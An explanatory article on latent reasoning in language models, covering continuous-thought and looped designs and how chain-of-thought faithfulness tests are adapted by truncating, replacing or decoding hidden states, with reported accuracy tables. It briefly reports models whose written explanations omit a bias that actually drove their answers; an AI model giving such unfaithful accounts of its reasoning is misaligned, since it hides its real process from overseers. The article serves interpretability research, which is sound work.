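# Testing latent reasoning by truncation, intervention and decoding

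## Latent reasoning and the faithfulness tests designed for written reasoning

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model does in vectors of numbers, without writing it down, before it answers a question. Every language model does some of this. A few recent ones do it by design, either by feeding an internal vector back in as the next input or by running the same layers several times. These extra steps leave no text to inspect, so researchers have to test what they contribute by stopping them early, overwriting them, or translating them into words. Several of these experiments are based on tests published in 2023 for models that write out their reasoning.

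### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then works on that vector. Each layer pulls in information from earlier positions in the text (the attention step), transforms the result, and adds its output to the vector it received. The running total at a given position is the residual stream, and its value after any one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state $h_t$ by an output matrix $W$. This gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

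$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. In the survey *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "explicit space" or "verbal space" for the tokens in this process and "latent space" for the vectors.

Written reasoning, usually called chain-of-thought, consists of intermediate steps that a model produces as text before its answer. It helps partly because of how information moves through the model. At each position, information passes up through the layers once, so to get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write it as a token and read that token as its next input. For example, a model that has written "7.2%" can start its next step from that figure.

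The written steps are a bottleneck only on the path that runs through the text. While the model works out its answer, attention also reaches the hidden states at every earlier position, including those of the question, and these hold much more information than the words at those positions. The model can therefore reach its answer without using the written steps. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it accurately describes the process that produced the answer, and by 2023 they had clear cases where it did not. Turpin and colleagues showed models examples with a built-in bias, and the models followed the bias in their answers but never mentioned it in their explanations.

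### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, could not independently observe the model's real process, so they edited its written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They mainly tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from eight collections. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of reasoning, four sentences long on average, and then asked for a final choice.

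In early answering, the model answers the same question repeatedly, first with none of its written reasoning, then with one more sentence each time until it has the full chain. The score measures how often these answers match the one given with the full chain. It is an area over the curve, which is 0 if cutting the chain never matters and grows the more it does. The area was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.

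An unchanged answer shows only that the model did not need the sentences after the cut to reach that answer. Lanham and colleagues call such sentences post-hoc. They can still be a true description, since someone who sees an answer at once can write an honest account of why it is right. A changed answer does not necessarily mean that the text helped. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing the steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the area was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks.

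Inserting mistakes is a more precise version of the same test. A separate model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the assistant continued the reasoning from there. One question stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, which makes 7.2% of the population. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the assistant computed 6%, and since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%. The experimenter knows the error and can work out what it should lead to, so a matching result is evidence that the assistant used the content of the sentence. The published score is weaker evidence because it counts only whether the answer changed. Areas ranged from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy.

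The filler test checks whether written reasoning helps because of its words or because a longer text gives the model more positions to compute at. Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with ellipses, up to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question, and accuracy did not rise on any task. Extra positions alone therefore did not help this model, which had not been trained to use filler. Pfau and colleagues later found that, with training, filler does help on problems a model can solve in parallel.

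The last test, paraphrasing, checks whether the wording of the chain of thought encodes information that a reader would miss. A model that was not given the question reworded the opening sentences of the chain, and the assistant continued from the new wording. Accuracy stayed close to the original, so the exact wording probably did not carry the useful information.

The results of these tests depend heavily on whether the model needs the steps to solve the task. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, the written steps mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. On easy tasks, then, both written and latent steps are likely to appear unused.

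Later papers use these measurements to label reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) scores each example separately. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces everything after some step, the steps from there on count as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that replaces the whole chain with a single ellipsis and scores faithfulness as 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it does not. The 2023 test used filler dots to find out whether extra positions raise accuracy, whereas these later versions test whether the answer depends on the text. Such dependence is not enough to show that the text is faithful, because a model can depend on text that misdescribes its reasoning.

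In all these tests, explicit reasoning means the written steps, and the experimenter attributes to them whatever part of the model's behaviour changes when the text changes. The 2023 tests do not observe implicit reasoning, which is intermediate computation in hidden states that never passes through written steps. If the model still answers correctly when the chain is empty, it either reasoned implicitly or remembered the answer, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the test. The method compares behaviour with and without the written text, so it cannot be used when there is no text to remove.

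### Continuous thoughts

A latent iteration is one step of repeated hidden computation. In one family of models, each iteration produces a continuous thought, a hidden-state vector that goes back into the model as its next input in place of a word. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$h_k = F_\theta\big(E(x), z_1, \dots, z_k\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad z_{k+1} = g(h_k)$$

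where $E(x)$ is the embedded question, $F_\theta$ is the full stack of layers, "last" picks out the final position, and $g$ is whatever happens to the vector on its way back to the input. After $K$ thoughts the model returns to producing words.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, the best-known example. Its $g$ is the identity, so the last hidden state, already normalised, becomes the next input. Special tokens mark the start and end of the latent phase. The model does not normally decode its thoughts into words, but an experimenter can compute $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$ at a thought to see which tokens have the highest probabilities. This readout is called the logit lens.

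Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps and is then trained in stages. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, until no text is left before the answer. With $c = 2$ for arithmetic and $c = 1$ for logic, the finished models use six thoughts in each case. The training loss is computed only on the remaining text, so a thought only has to help predict that text, whether or not it represents the step it replaced. On grade-school arithmetic, Coconut built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 34.1% accuracy with the stages and 14.4% without them.

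Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, got rid of the stages. One model learns two tasks at once. As "teacher" it learns to produce the written steps and the answer, and as "student" it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", across all $M$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\,\big|$$

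The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that this loss adjusts only the student's side. CODI's $g$ is a small learned two-layer network followed by normalisation. Shen and colleagues also dropped the last written step from the teacher's text, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from it and the hidden state at the colon would hold little reasoning worth passing on. Accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7% when they kept that step, and to 24.5% when they removed the alignment loss. At 43.7%, CODI on GPT-2 nearly matched the same model trained to write its steps (44.1%). As with Coconut, no individual thought has a target, so the third thought need not correspond to the third step, or to any step.

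Both designs give the model extra positions and a feedback path from the top of the stack to the bottom. Pause tokens add the positions without the feedback. A pause token is a special token with a learned embedding, which the experimenter inserts between question and answer. It gives the model another position to compute at, as filler text does, but its input vector does not depend on what the model has computed so far. Hao and colleagues trained a version of Coconut with pause tokens in place of the thoughts and the same staged removal of text. This version is a matched control, meaning a model with the same training data but without the mechanism being tested. If Coconut can do something that this control cannot, the feedback may be responsible.

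### Looped models

The other kind of latent iteration repeats layers instead of adding positions. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, so its basic update is $h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r)$, with the same weights $\theta$ in every repetition. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) excludes continuous thoughts from this class because they add positions instead of repeating layers.

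Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight physical layers. Two layers, the prelude $P$, process the input once. Four layers form the core $R$, which loops. Two more, the coda $C$, turn the final state into a prediction:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

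The state starts as random noise, and the core receives the processed input $e$ at every loop. This lets the loop settle on much the same result from different starting states, whereas without $e$ the result would depend only on the starting state. Because the core receives the input again each time, a state that an experimenter damages at one loop may also recover at the next. In training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random, with a mean of 32, and applied the loss only to the output of the coda. At 32 loops, the input passes through 132 layers.

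Ouro, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loops the entire stack. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the stack, then

$$h^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x), \qquad h^{(t)} = \mathcal{M}\big(h^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h^{(t)}\big)$$

Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and its 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Both run their layers four times, so the larger one applies 192 layers in total. The designers began with eight loops but halved the number after training became unstable. Unlike Huginn, Ouro makes a prediction at the end of every loop, and the training loss covers all of these predictions. A small gate estimates the probability of stopping at each loop, and these probabilities weight the losses. Another term rewards spreading the probabilities across loops, since the weight would otherwise shift to the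 last one. Wang and Reid (2026) stress in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that this training forces the state at the end of each loop to be decodable, which matters to anyone trying to read the model. Huginn's training puts this pressure on intermediate states only through the random choice of when to stop.

Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions to one kind of problem and then answer with hardly any text. The looped models Huginn and Ouro learn from general text and run their loops for every token they produce. They can also write out a chain-of-thought, so one answer may draw on both latent and written reasoning.

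Papers on latent reasoning use "implicit" in different senses. Shen and colleagues call continuous thoughts "implicit" because they are not words. Zhu and colleagues call Coconut's feedback explicit, because the vector visibly re-enters as input, and reserve "implicit" for looping. Under the definition given earlier, both feedback and looping are implicit, since neither passes through written steps. Unwritten reasoning can still take place either in the latent iterations or in the ordinary pass through the layers while the model processes the question, a distinction that was not needed for the 2023 tests.

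### The test problems

The same three datasets appear in nearly all the experiments on continuous thoughts. One of them, GSM8k-Aug, contains about 385,000 grade-school arithmetic problems. Deng and colleagues produced it by having GPT-4 expand an earlier collection, GSM8k. Its solutions contain only equations, with no prose. One problem asks how much a man spends per year on cutting his lawn if the grass grows half an inch a month, he has it cut back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, and each cut costs $100. The solution is 4−2=2, 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300. Researchers can look for each intermediate number inside a continuous thought.

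PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories. A PrOntoQA problem lists rules such as "each yumpus is a lorpus" and asks whether a statement about an individual is true or false, which takes six steps to work out. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues created, asks which of two categories an individual belongs to, such as whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The rules form a directed graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links. Only the right category can be reached from Tom, and many links don't lead to it. The shortest path to the right category averages 3.8 steps. Random guessing scores about 50% on both datasets.

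The accuracies that Hao and colleagues report for GPT-2 show how differently the three behave:

| Training | GSM8k | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no steps | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut, six continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, staged training | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Pause tokens, no written solutions in training | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |

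On PrOntoQA, a model that never saw a reasoning step answers nearly every question correctly, so testing the steps can reveal little. On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so do pause tokens with the same staged training, so most of the gain seems to come from the staging. Feeding the vector back appears to help only on arithmetic, by about 10 points.

### Carrying the tests over

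Faithfulness tests for written reasoning were designed to check whether the text misdescribes the model's computation. A continuous thought is part of that computation, not a description of it. Aswal and colleagues call it "hidden computation, not hidden explanation." It therefore makes sense to measure how much the answer depends on the continuous thought. The old tests can be adapted to do this, with varying success.

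| Test on written reasoning | Latent version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering: cut the text after each sentence | Truncation: end the thoughts or loops before their usual number and force an answer | The cut has no known place in the argument, because a thought is not a sentence |
| Inserted mistake: falsify one sentence | Replacement: overwrite a state with zeros, an average, noise or an edited vector. Swap: overwrite it with the state from another problem | Nobody can see what a "mistake" in a vector would be; only a swap yields a specific wrong answer to predict |
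| Filler text: dots in place of the chain | Pause tokens, or one fixed vector, in place of the thoughts | Little, provided that the model has trained with the substitute |
| Paraphrase: same meaning, new words | No true equivalent | A vector has no second wording |
| Reading the chain | Decoding: apply the output matrix, or a fitted readout, to the state | The words come from the researcher's instrument and not from the model's own output |

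Truncation is the faithfulness test that transfers most easily to latent reasoning. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) insert the token that closes the latent phase after zero to five of the usual six thoughts. They find that models often do not need the thoughts, and that when they do, the thoughts are often decodable. But truncating latent thoughts has a problem that early answering did not. Coconut was trained with fewer thoughts only in its earlier stages, when it wrote out the rest of the solution. It was never trained to answer immediately after two thoughts, for example, so a wrong answer might reflect the unfamiliar format as much as the missing computation. This is less of a problem for looped models such as Huginn, which was trained with random numbers of loops, and Ouro, which was trained to predict at the end of each loop.

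The inserted-mistake test loses more when applied to latent reasoning. The Huhulian example was persuasive because anyone could follow the false 20% through to 6%, but noise added to a vector doesn't imply any particular answer. If the answer changes, the thought may have carried something the model needed, or the noise may have produced a state unlike any the model has processed before and disrupted all the later computation. Replacing the thought with one from another problem restores some of the lost precision. The donor problem has a known answer and known intermediate values, so the researcher can predict what the model should answer if it uses the thought.

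The paraphrase test does not seem adaptable to latent reasoning. It works on written reasoning because a reader can judge, without consulting the model being tested, that two sentences mean the same thing. No reader can do this for vectors. If two vectors were instead counted as equivalent whenever the model gives the same answer with either, any model would pass the test by definition.

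## Stopping continuous thoughts early or removing them

To truncate a model that normally produces $K$ continuous thoughts, the experimenter inserts the token that ends the latent phase after $k$ thoughts, which makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this with the same weights for every $k$ from 0 to $K$ gives the answers $\hat{y}^{(0)}, \dots, \hat{y}^{(K)}$, where $\hat{y}^{(K)}$ comes from a normal run.

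### Counting the thoughts a model needs

Dilgren and Wiegreffe reduce each series to two numbers. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts at which the model gives the same answer as in the full run. The stable match is the smallest number from which it keeps giving that answer:

$$k_{\text{first}} = \min\{k : \hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}^{(K)}\}, \qquad k_{\text{stable}} = \min\{k : \hat{y}^{(j)} = \hat{y}^{(K)} \text{ for all } j \ge k\}$$

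Suppose that a model working on the lawn problem, whose answer is 300, gave these answers:

| Thoughts allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 100 | 400 | 300 | 1200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The first match is 2 and the stable match is 4. The answer of 300 after two thoughts could be luck, or the model could have reached the answer and then lost it. Neither number depends on the correct answer, so a model that answered 400 every time would be wrong but would still have a first match and a stable match of 0.

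Truncated answers are most likely to match by chance when there are only two possible answers, as in ProsQA and PrOntoQA. If every truncated answer were a coin flip, the first match would come after about one of the six thoughts on average (16%), and the stable match after about five (84%). So a low first match on these puzzles is weak evidence, but independent guesses would rarely produce a low stable match.

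*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the truncated answers with the correct one. Its score $S(k)$ is the share of problems that the model has answered correctly at one or more of the stopping points from 1 to $k$. The score can't fall as $k$ increases, so the model in the example would get credit at two thoughts and keep it at three, even though it then outputs 1200. $S(6)$ can therefore be higher than the model's real accuracy, and on multiple-choice questions each stopping point gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

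### What truncation shows on logic and arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models using GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B (about ten times larger) as base models. For comparison, they also truncated the reasoning of models that write it out, removing whole steps. The table gives the average stable match as a percentage of the thoughts or steps available.

| Base model and dataset | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
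|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, GSM8k-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, GSM8k-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models need almost none of their thoughts. CODI needs the most, at 4.0%, which is a quarter of one thought per puzzle. The written-reasoning models need between 47% and 98% of their steps on the same puzzles.

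The thoughts could still have increased the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this by tracking the probability of the final answer as they allowed more thoughts. On both sets of puzzles, the probability was close to 1 even with no thoughts. On arithmetic, it rose with each additional thought.

Arithmetic is also where the stable matches are well above zero, but they vary a lot. Coconut on GPT-2 needs about four of its six thoughts on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Coconut on Llama needs fewer than one and a half, but the thoughts add little to that model's accuracy, since it solves 35.7% of the problems and a Llama trained to answer directly solves 30.1%.

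Truncation measures how many reasoning steps a particular trained model needs, and another model may solve the same task without any. On PrOntoQA, a Llama that writes its reasoning needs over half of its steps before its answer settles, but a Llama trained only on questions and answers gets 99.8%. The high figures for written reasoning therefore don't mean that the puzzles require steps.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, ran a similar test on four kinds of latent model. On ProsQA, reducing the number of thoughts, even to zero, barely changed the accuracy of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, a version of CODI with an extra loss that makes each thought decodable into a written step. But accuracy did fall for CoLaR, which learns to match each thought to an average over several consecutive tokens of the written solution.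 Without thoughts, CoLaR scored about 50% on ProsQA, which is chance, and nearly zero on arithmetic, while CODI on Llama still solved about 30% of the arithmetic problems.

Cui and colleagues attribute CoLaR's dependence to its training, which ties every thought to part of the written solution, leaving less room for shortcuts. That may be part of the reason, but SIM-CoT's training also ties each thought to a written step, and its accuracy on ProsQA hardly changed. CoLaR's arithmetic result is also hard to interpret. A model trained to answer directly gets 17% on GPT-2 and 30% on Llama, so CoLaR's near-zero score suggests that it has trouble answering in this format at all.

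The other truncation results show the same difference between tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on arithmetic problems often kept rising up to the sixth thought, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, levelled off after the first few.

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, tested a CODI model on 1,000 three-step arithmetic problems. Accuracy jumped at the fifth thought, and the sixth did not raise it further, although the model always used six in training.

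An earlier version of the test seemed to show the opposite for ProsQA, probably because Coconut made fewer errors when it wrote less. Hao and colleagues also moved the closing token, but they let Coconut write out any remaining steps. Accuracy rose with the number of thoughts, which they took as a sign that the thoughts were helping the model search. However, each extra thought also replaced a written step, and models that write out their reasoning on ProsQA often invent links that the puzzle doesn't contain. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe allowed no written steps at any stopping point, the benefit of extra thoughts disappeared.

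### Removing every thought

Aswal and colleagues compared accuracy with all six thoughts and with none. They tested Coconut, CODI and two controls. The first control is the pause-token version of Coconut. The second is a Coconut model trained on a perturbed schedule, where each training step has a 30% chance of using a stage other than the scheduled one. Each table cell shows accuracy with thoughts and then without them.

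| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Coconut, perturbed schedule | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |

Removing the continuous thoughts barely changes accuracy on ProsQA, except that the perturbed Coconut on GPT-2 drops by about four points. On arithmetic, Coconut on GPT-2 loses more than three quarters of its accuracy and CODI loses about two fifths, while the perturbed Coconut becomes more accurate.

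The thoughts sometimes lead a model away from a correct answer, which the net changes in accuracy don't show. Of the 1,319 arithmetic problems, CODI on GPT-2 solved 297 only with its thoughts and 72 only without them. (These counts come from the paper's significance tests, in which CODI scored 24.8% after removal rather than 25.6%.) Coconut solved 391 only with its thoughts and 21 only without them. The perturbed Coconut solved 74 only with them and 184 only without them, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

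### Separating the thoughts from the training

If a latent model can solve the logic puzzles just as well without its thoughts, its advantage over a model trained to answer directly probably comes from its training, as the pause-token results already suggested. The same could be true on arithmetic. Shen and colleagues, who introduced CODI, reported that it scored 55.6% on arithmetic with Llama, compared with 30.9% for a direct-answer model. But the direct-answer model was trained only on questions and answers, while CODI also learned from hundreds of thousands of written solutions, because the same weights serve as its teacher. Training on those solutions could have improved what CODI computes while reading the question, before it generates any thoughts.

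Cywinski and colleagues dealt with this by training a single model to answer in three modes. Special tokens after the question determine whether the model answers directly, writes out its reasoning first, or produces six continuous thoughts first. All three modes share the same weights and training data, so the direct mode is a fairer baseline for the latent one. They trained the model, a Llama 3.2 1B, on GSM8k and CommonsenseQA and also tested it on two other collections of arithmetic problems, MultiArith and SVAMP.

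| Mode | GSM8k | CommonsenseQA | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.7% | 67.2% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Continuous thoughts | 41.6% | 66.9% | 83.3% | 48.5% |
| Written reasoning | 42.1% | 64.8% | 80.4% | 48.5% |

On GSM8k, the gap between direct and latent answers shrinks from 24.7 points to 4.9. The continuous thoughts make no difference on CommonsenseQA, which is consistent with the early plateau that Li and colleagues saw. On MultiArith, however, the thoughts still add more than 15 points.

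Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the experiment with both kinds of latent model and both base models. On the logic puzzles, the direct and latent modes scored within half a percentage point of each other in every case. With GPT-2 and Coconut's training, both modes scored 94.2% on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 trained separately to answer directly scored 76.0%. A model trained with Coconut can therefore keep most of its advantage on ProsQA without producing any continuous thoughts when it answers.

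Hao and colleagues trained one version of Coconut in the same stages but without continuous thoughts. It scored 95.5% on ProsQA and 99.9% on PrOntoQA, nearly the same as the full Coconut. On arithmetic, it scored 21.6%, compared with 34.1% for the full model.

The arithmetic results from the three-mode models are harder to interpret. The table compares them with models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained for only one purpose.

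| Latent method and base model | Direct, trained separately | Latent, trained separately | Direct, three-mode | Latent, three-mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 16.8% | 33.1% | 22.4% | 22.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 16.8% | 42.2% | 27.8% | 33.7% |
| Coconut, Llama | 30.1% | 35.7% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| CODI, Llama | 30.1% | 56.0% | 36.1% | 33.7% |

With CODI on Llama, the thoughts lower accuracy by 2.4 points in one experiment, whereas Cywinski and colleagues found that they raise it by 4.9 points. The two experiments used different training data, so the size of the effect is still uncertain, but both results are far below 24.7 points.

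The table also shows that, for CODI on Llama, the gap closes mostly because the latent mode gets worse. It loses more than 22 points from shared training, while the direct mode gains 6. If the written solutions fully explained CODI's advantage, the direct mode should have risen towards 56%. Perhaps a model that also practises answering directly learns to do the arithmetic while it reads the question and never learns to make much use of its thoughts. Fitting three skills into a small model could also hurt the latent mode in particular. In either case, the three-mode baseline measures what thoughts add in a model that has learned to answer without them, which may be less than they add in a model with only one way to answer.

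This objection has little force on the logic puzzles, because the direct mode does reach the latent mode's level there. The three-mode comparison probably understates what the thoughts can do on arithmetic.

### When accuracy does not change

The ProsQA results show that the model can answer without the thoughts, but not that the thoughts have no effect when present. With the thoughts removed, the model can still attend to the hidden states of the question, and the direct-answer results show that these are enough. If the model has two ways to reach the answer and either is sufficient, removing one changes nothing, even if the model had been using it. Aswal and colleagues point out that language models often contain several circuits for the same behaviour, so the thoughts might influence the answer whenever they are present.

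The probability check doesn't rule out a second route that supports the same answer. The final answer already has a probability close to 1 with no thoughts, so a second route could barely raise it. To find such a route, an experimenter has to leave the thoughts in place and change their contents, as causal tracing does.

In arithmetic, the model also has a second route to the answer, though a less reliable one. Cywinski and colleagues found traces of intermediate results, and sometimes of the final answer, in the hidden states of the question itself. To test the thoughts without this information, they averaged the question's hidden states over 50 versions of the same problem, which blurred the numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. When they put the original thoughts back in, accuracy recovered to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal runs. The thoughts alone are enough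 for some problems, but for many correct answers the model seems to need the question's hidden states as well.

### When accuracy falls

If stopping the thoughts early or removing them lowers accuracy, the model may have needed them, or the unfamiliar format may be to blame. In Hao and colleagues' recipe for arithmetic, Coconut spends roughly the last 35 of its 50 passes through the training data on problems with six thoughts and no written steps, and it never practises answering straight after the question.

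The pause-token model on Llama shows how large this effect can be. Without its pause tokens, it falls from 26.8% to 3.9% on arithmetic, below the 7.7% that Llama gets with no training on these problems. A Llama trained to answer directly, without pause tokens, gets about 30%, so the 23-point drop can't come from losing computation that the model could only do with pause tokens. The model had learned to answer after a fixed series of tokens, and those tokens were now missing.

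Coconut's fall from 35.7% to 7.7% on GPT-2 looks similar. The final figure is less than half of the 16.8% that a direct-answer GPT-2 achieves. The version of Coconut trained without thoughts better shows what they contribute, because it answers in the format it was trained on. It scored 12.5 points below the full Coconut, whereas removing the thoughts after training lowers the score by 28 points. These numbers come from different training runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more than half of the fall comes from the unfamiliar format rather than from losing what the thoughts contribute.

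Not every unfamiliar input does this much damage, so the effect has to be measured in each case. Cywinski and colleagues' model was always trained with six thoughts but did at least as well with five. CODI on GPT-2, also trained only with six, still scores about 25% with none, well above the direct-answer baseline.

The perturbed Coconut is a useful case because its training keeps returning to other stages, including one where problems have no continuous thoughts and are followed by a full written solution. Removing its thoughts therefore gives it a kind of input it was trained on. Its arithmetic accuracy then rises by 8.3 points on GPT-2 and falls by 2.4 points on Llama, where the ordinary Coconut's falls by 21.

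The most likely explanation for the rise is that the perturbed Coconut goes back to writing out its steps when its continuous thoughts are removed. Its arithmetic accuracy without them is 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning. This would also explain why its accuracy on the ProsQA puzzles falls towards the 79.0% that GPT-2 scores with written reasoning. If so, the experiment replaced latent reasoning with written reasoning, and it provides little evidence of how well the model does with neither. Counting the words the model produces before its answer would settle the question.

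## Replacing continuous thoughts with noise, averages or edited vectors

Unlike truncation, replacement keeps the format the model was trained on and changes only the contents of the thoughts. The experimenter runs the model to thought $k$, overwrites the vector $z_k$ with another vector $\tilde{z}_k$ just before it re-enters as input, and lets the model continue.

Replacing a thought still leaves the model an extra position to compute at, as a pause token does. Replacement therefore tests whether the model depends on the vector it fed back, but not whether it depends on the extra position.

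The result depends on what goes in place of the thought. Experimenters have used five kinds of vector:

| Replacement | Vector in place of $z_k$ | What survives of the thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing |
| Position mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} z_k^{(i)}$, over $N$ problems | Whatever thoughts at position $k$ have in common |
| Norm-matched noise | $\lVert z_k\rVert\,\varepsilon/\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)$ | Its length |
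| Uninformative but realistic vector | A thought built from unrelated material | The general form of a thought |
| Probe-guided edit | $z_k + \epsilon v$, with $\epsilon$ as small as possible | Nearly everything except one property |

### Two ways to count the damage

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all of a model's thoughts at once with zeros, position means or norm-matched noise, and measured the result in two ways. The output change rate is the share of problems on which the answer changes. The preserved-when-correct rate is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. If $\hat{y}^{\text{clean}}$ is the answer in a normal run, $\hat{y}^{\text{patch}}$ the answer after replacement and $y$ the correct answer, then

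$$\mathrm{OCR} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}^{\text{patch}} \neq \hat{y}^{\text{clean}}\big], \qquad \mathrm{PWC} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}^{\text{patch}} = y \,\big|\, \hat{y}^{\text{clean}} = y\big]$$

The change rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which the preserved-when-correct rate ignores. Both rates depend on the number of possible answers. A replacement that reduced a model to guessing would change about half its answers on two-choice puzzles and nearly all of them on problems with open numerical answers.

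### Sensitivity over the course of training

Most experiments test only the finished model, but Jin and colleagues also tested copies saved during training. In a GPT-2 Coconut model learning ProsQA, noise changed 13.9% of answers after six passes through the training data, when the model had one thought. It changed 3.8% after 20 passes, with three thoughts, and none after 48 passes, with all six. Two further training runs, followed for 25 passes, showed the same decline. Noise in the first thought alone changed 4% of answers after 15 passes and none after 48, so the growing number of thoughts does not explain the decline.

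Noise can make a model less sure of its answer without changing it, so Jin and colleagues also measured how much noise reduced the log-odds of the model's answer over the other option. On 68 puzzles, chosen by how the model handled edited versions of them, the median reduction was 1.87 after 15 passes (cutting the odds by a factor of about 6.5) and 0.20 after 48 (a factor of 1.2). Log-odds have no ceiling, unlike the probabilities in the truncation experiments, so the small reduction after 48 passes means the thoughts had lost nearly all their influence on these puzzles, even on the model's confidence.

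Arithmetic gave a different result, which depended on the answer format. Jin and colleagues trained one GPT-2 Coconut model on GSM8K problems with open numerical answers and another on the same problems with two options, the right answer and a distractor. The table shows how many answers changed under noise.

| Task | First saved copy tested | Last saved copy tested |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, two options | 13.9% | 0.0% |
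| GSM8K, two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K, open answer | 64.1% | 87.4% |

The training schedule could explain part of the rise on open answers, because the first copy has two thoughts and writes out the remaining steps, while the last has six thoughts and writes none. But the two-option model followed the same schedule and became less sensitive. Perhaps it learned to choose between two numbers without working out the exact answer, for example by ruling out an implausible one. The two models also started from different written-reasoning models, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference.

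With two answer options, Coconut scores 86.8% on validation problems and written reasoning scores 82.8%. With open answers, Coconut scores 35.6% and written reasoning 44.6%. Coconut therefore beats written reasoning in the format where it makes less use of its continuous thoughts.

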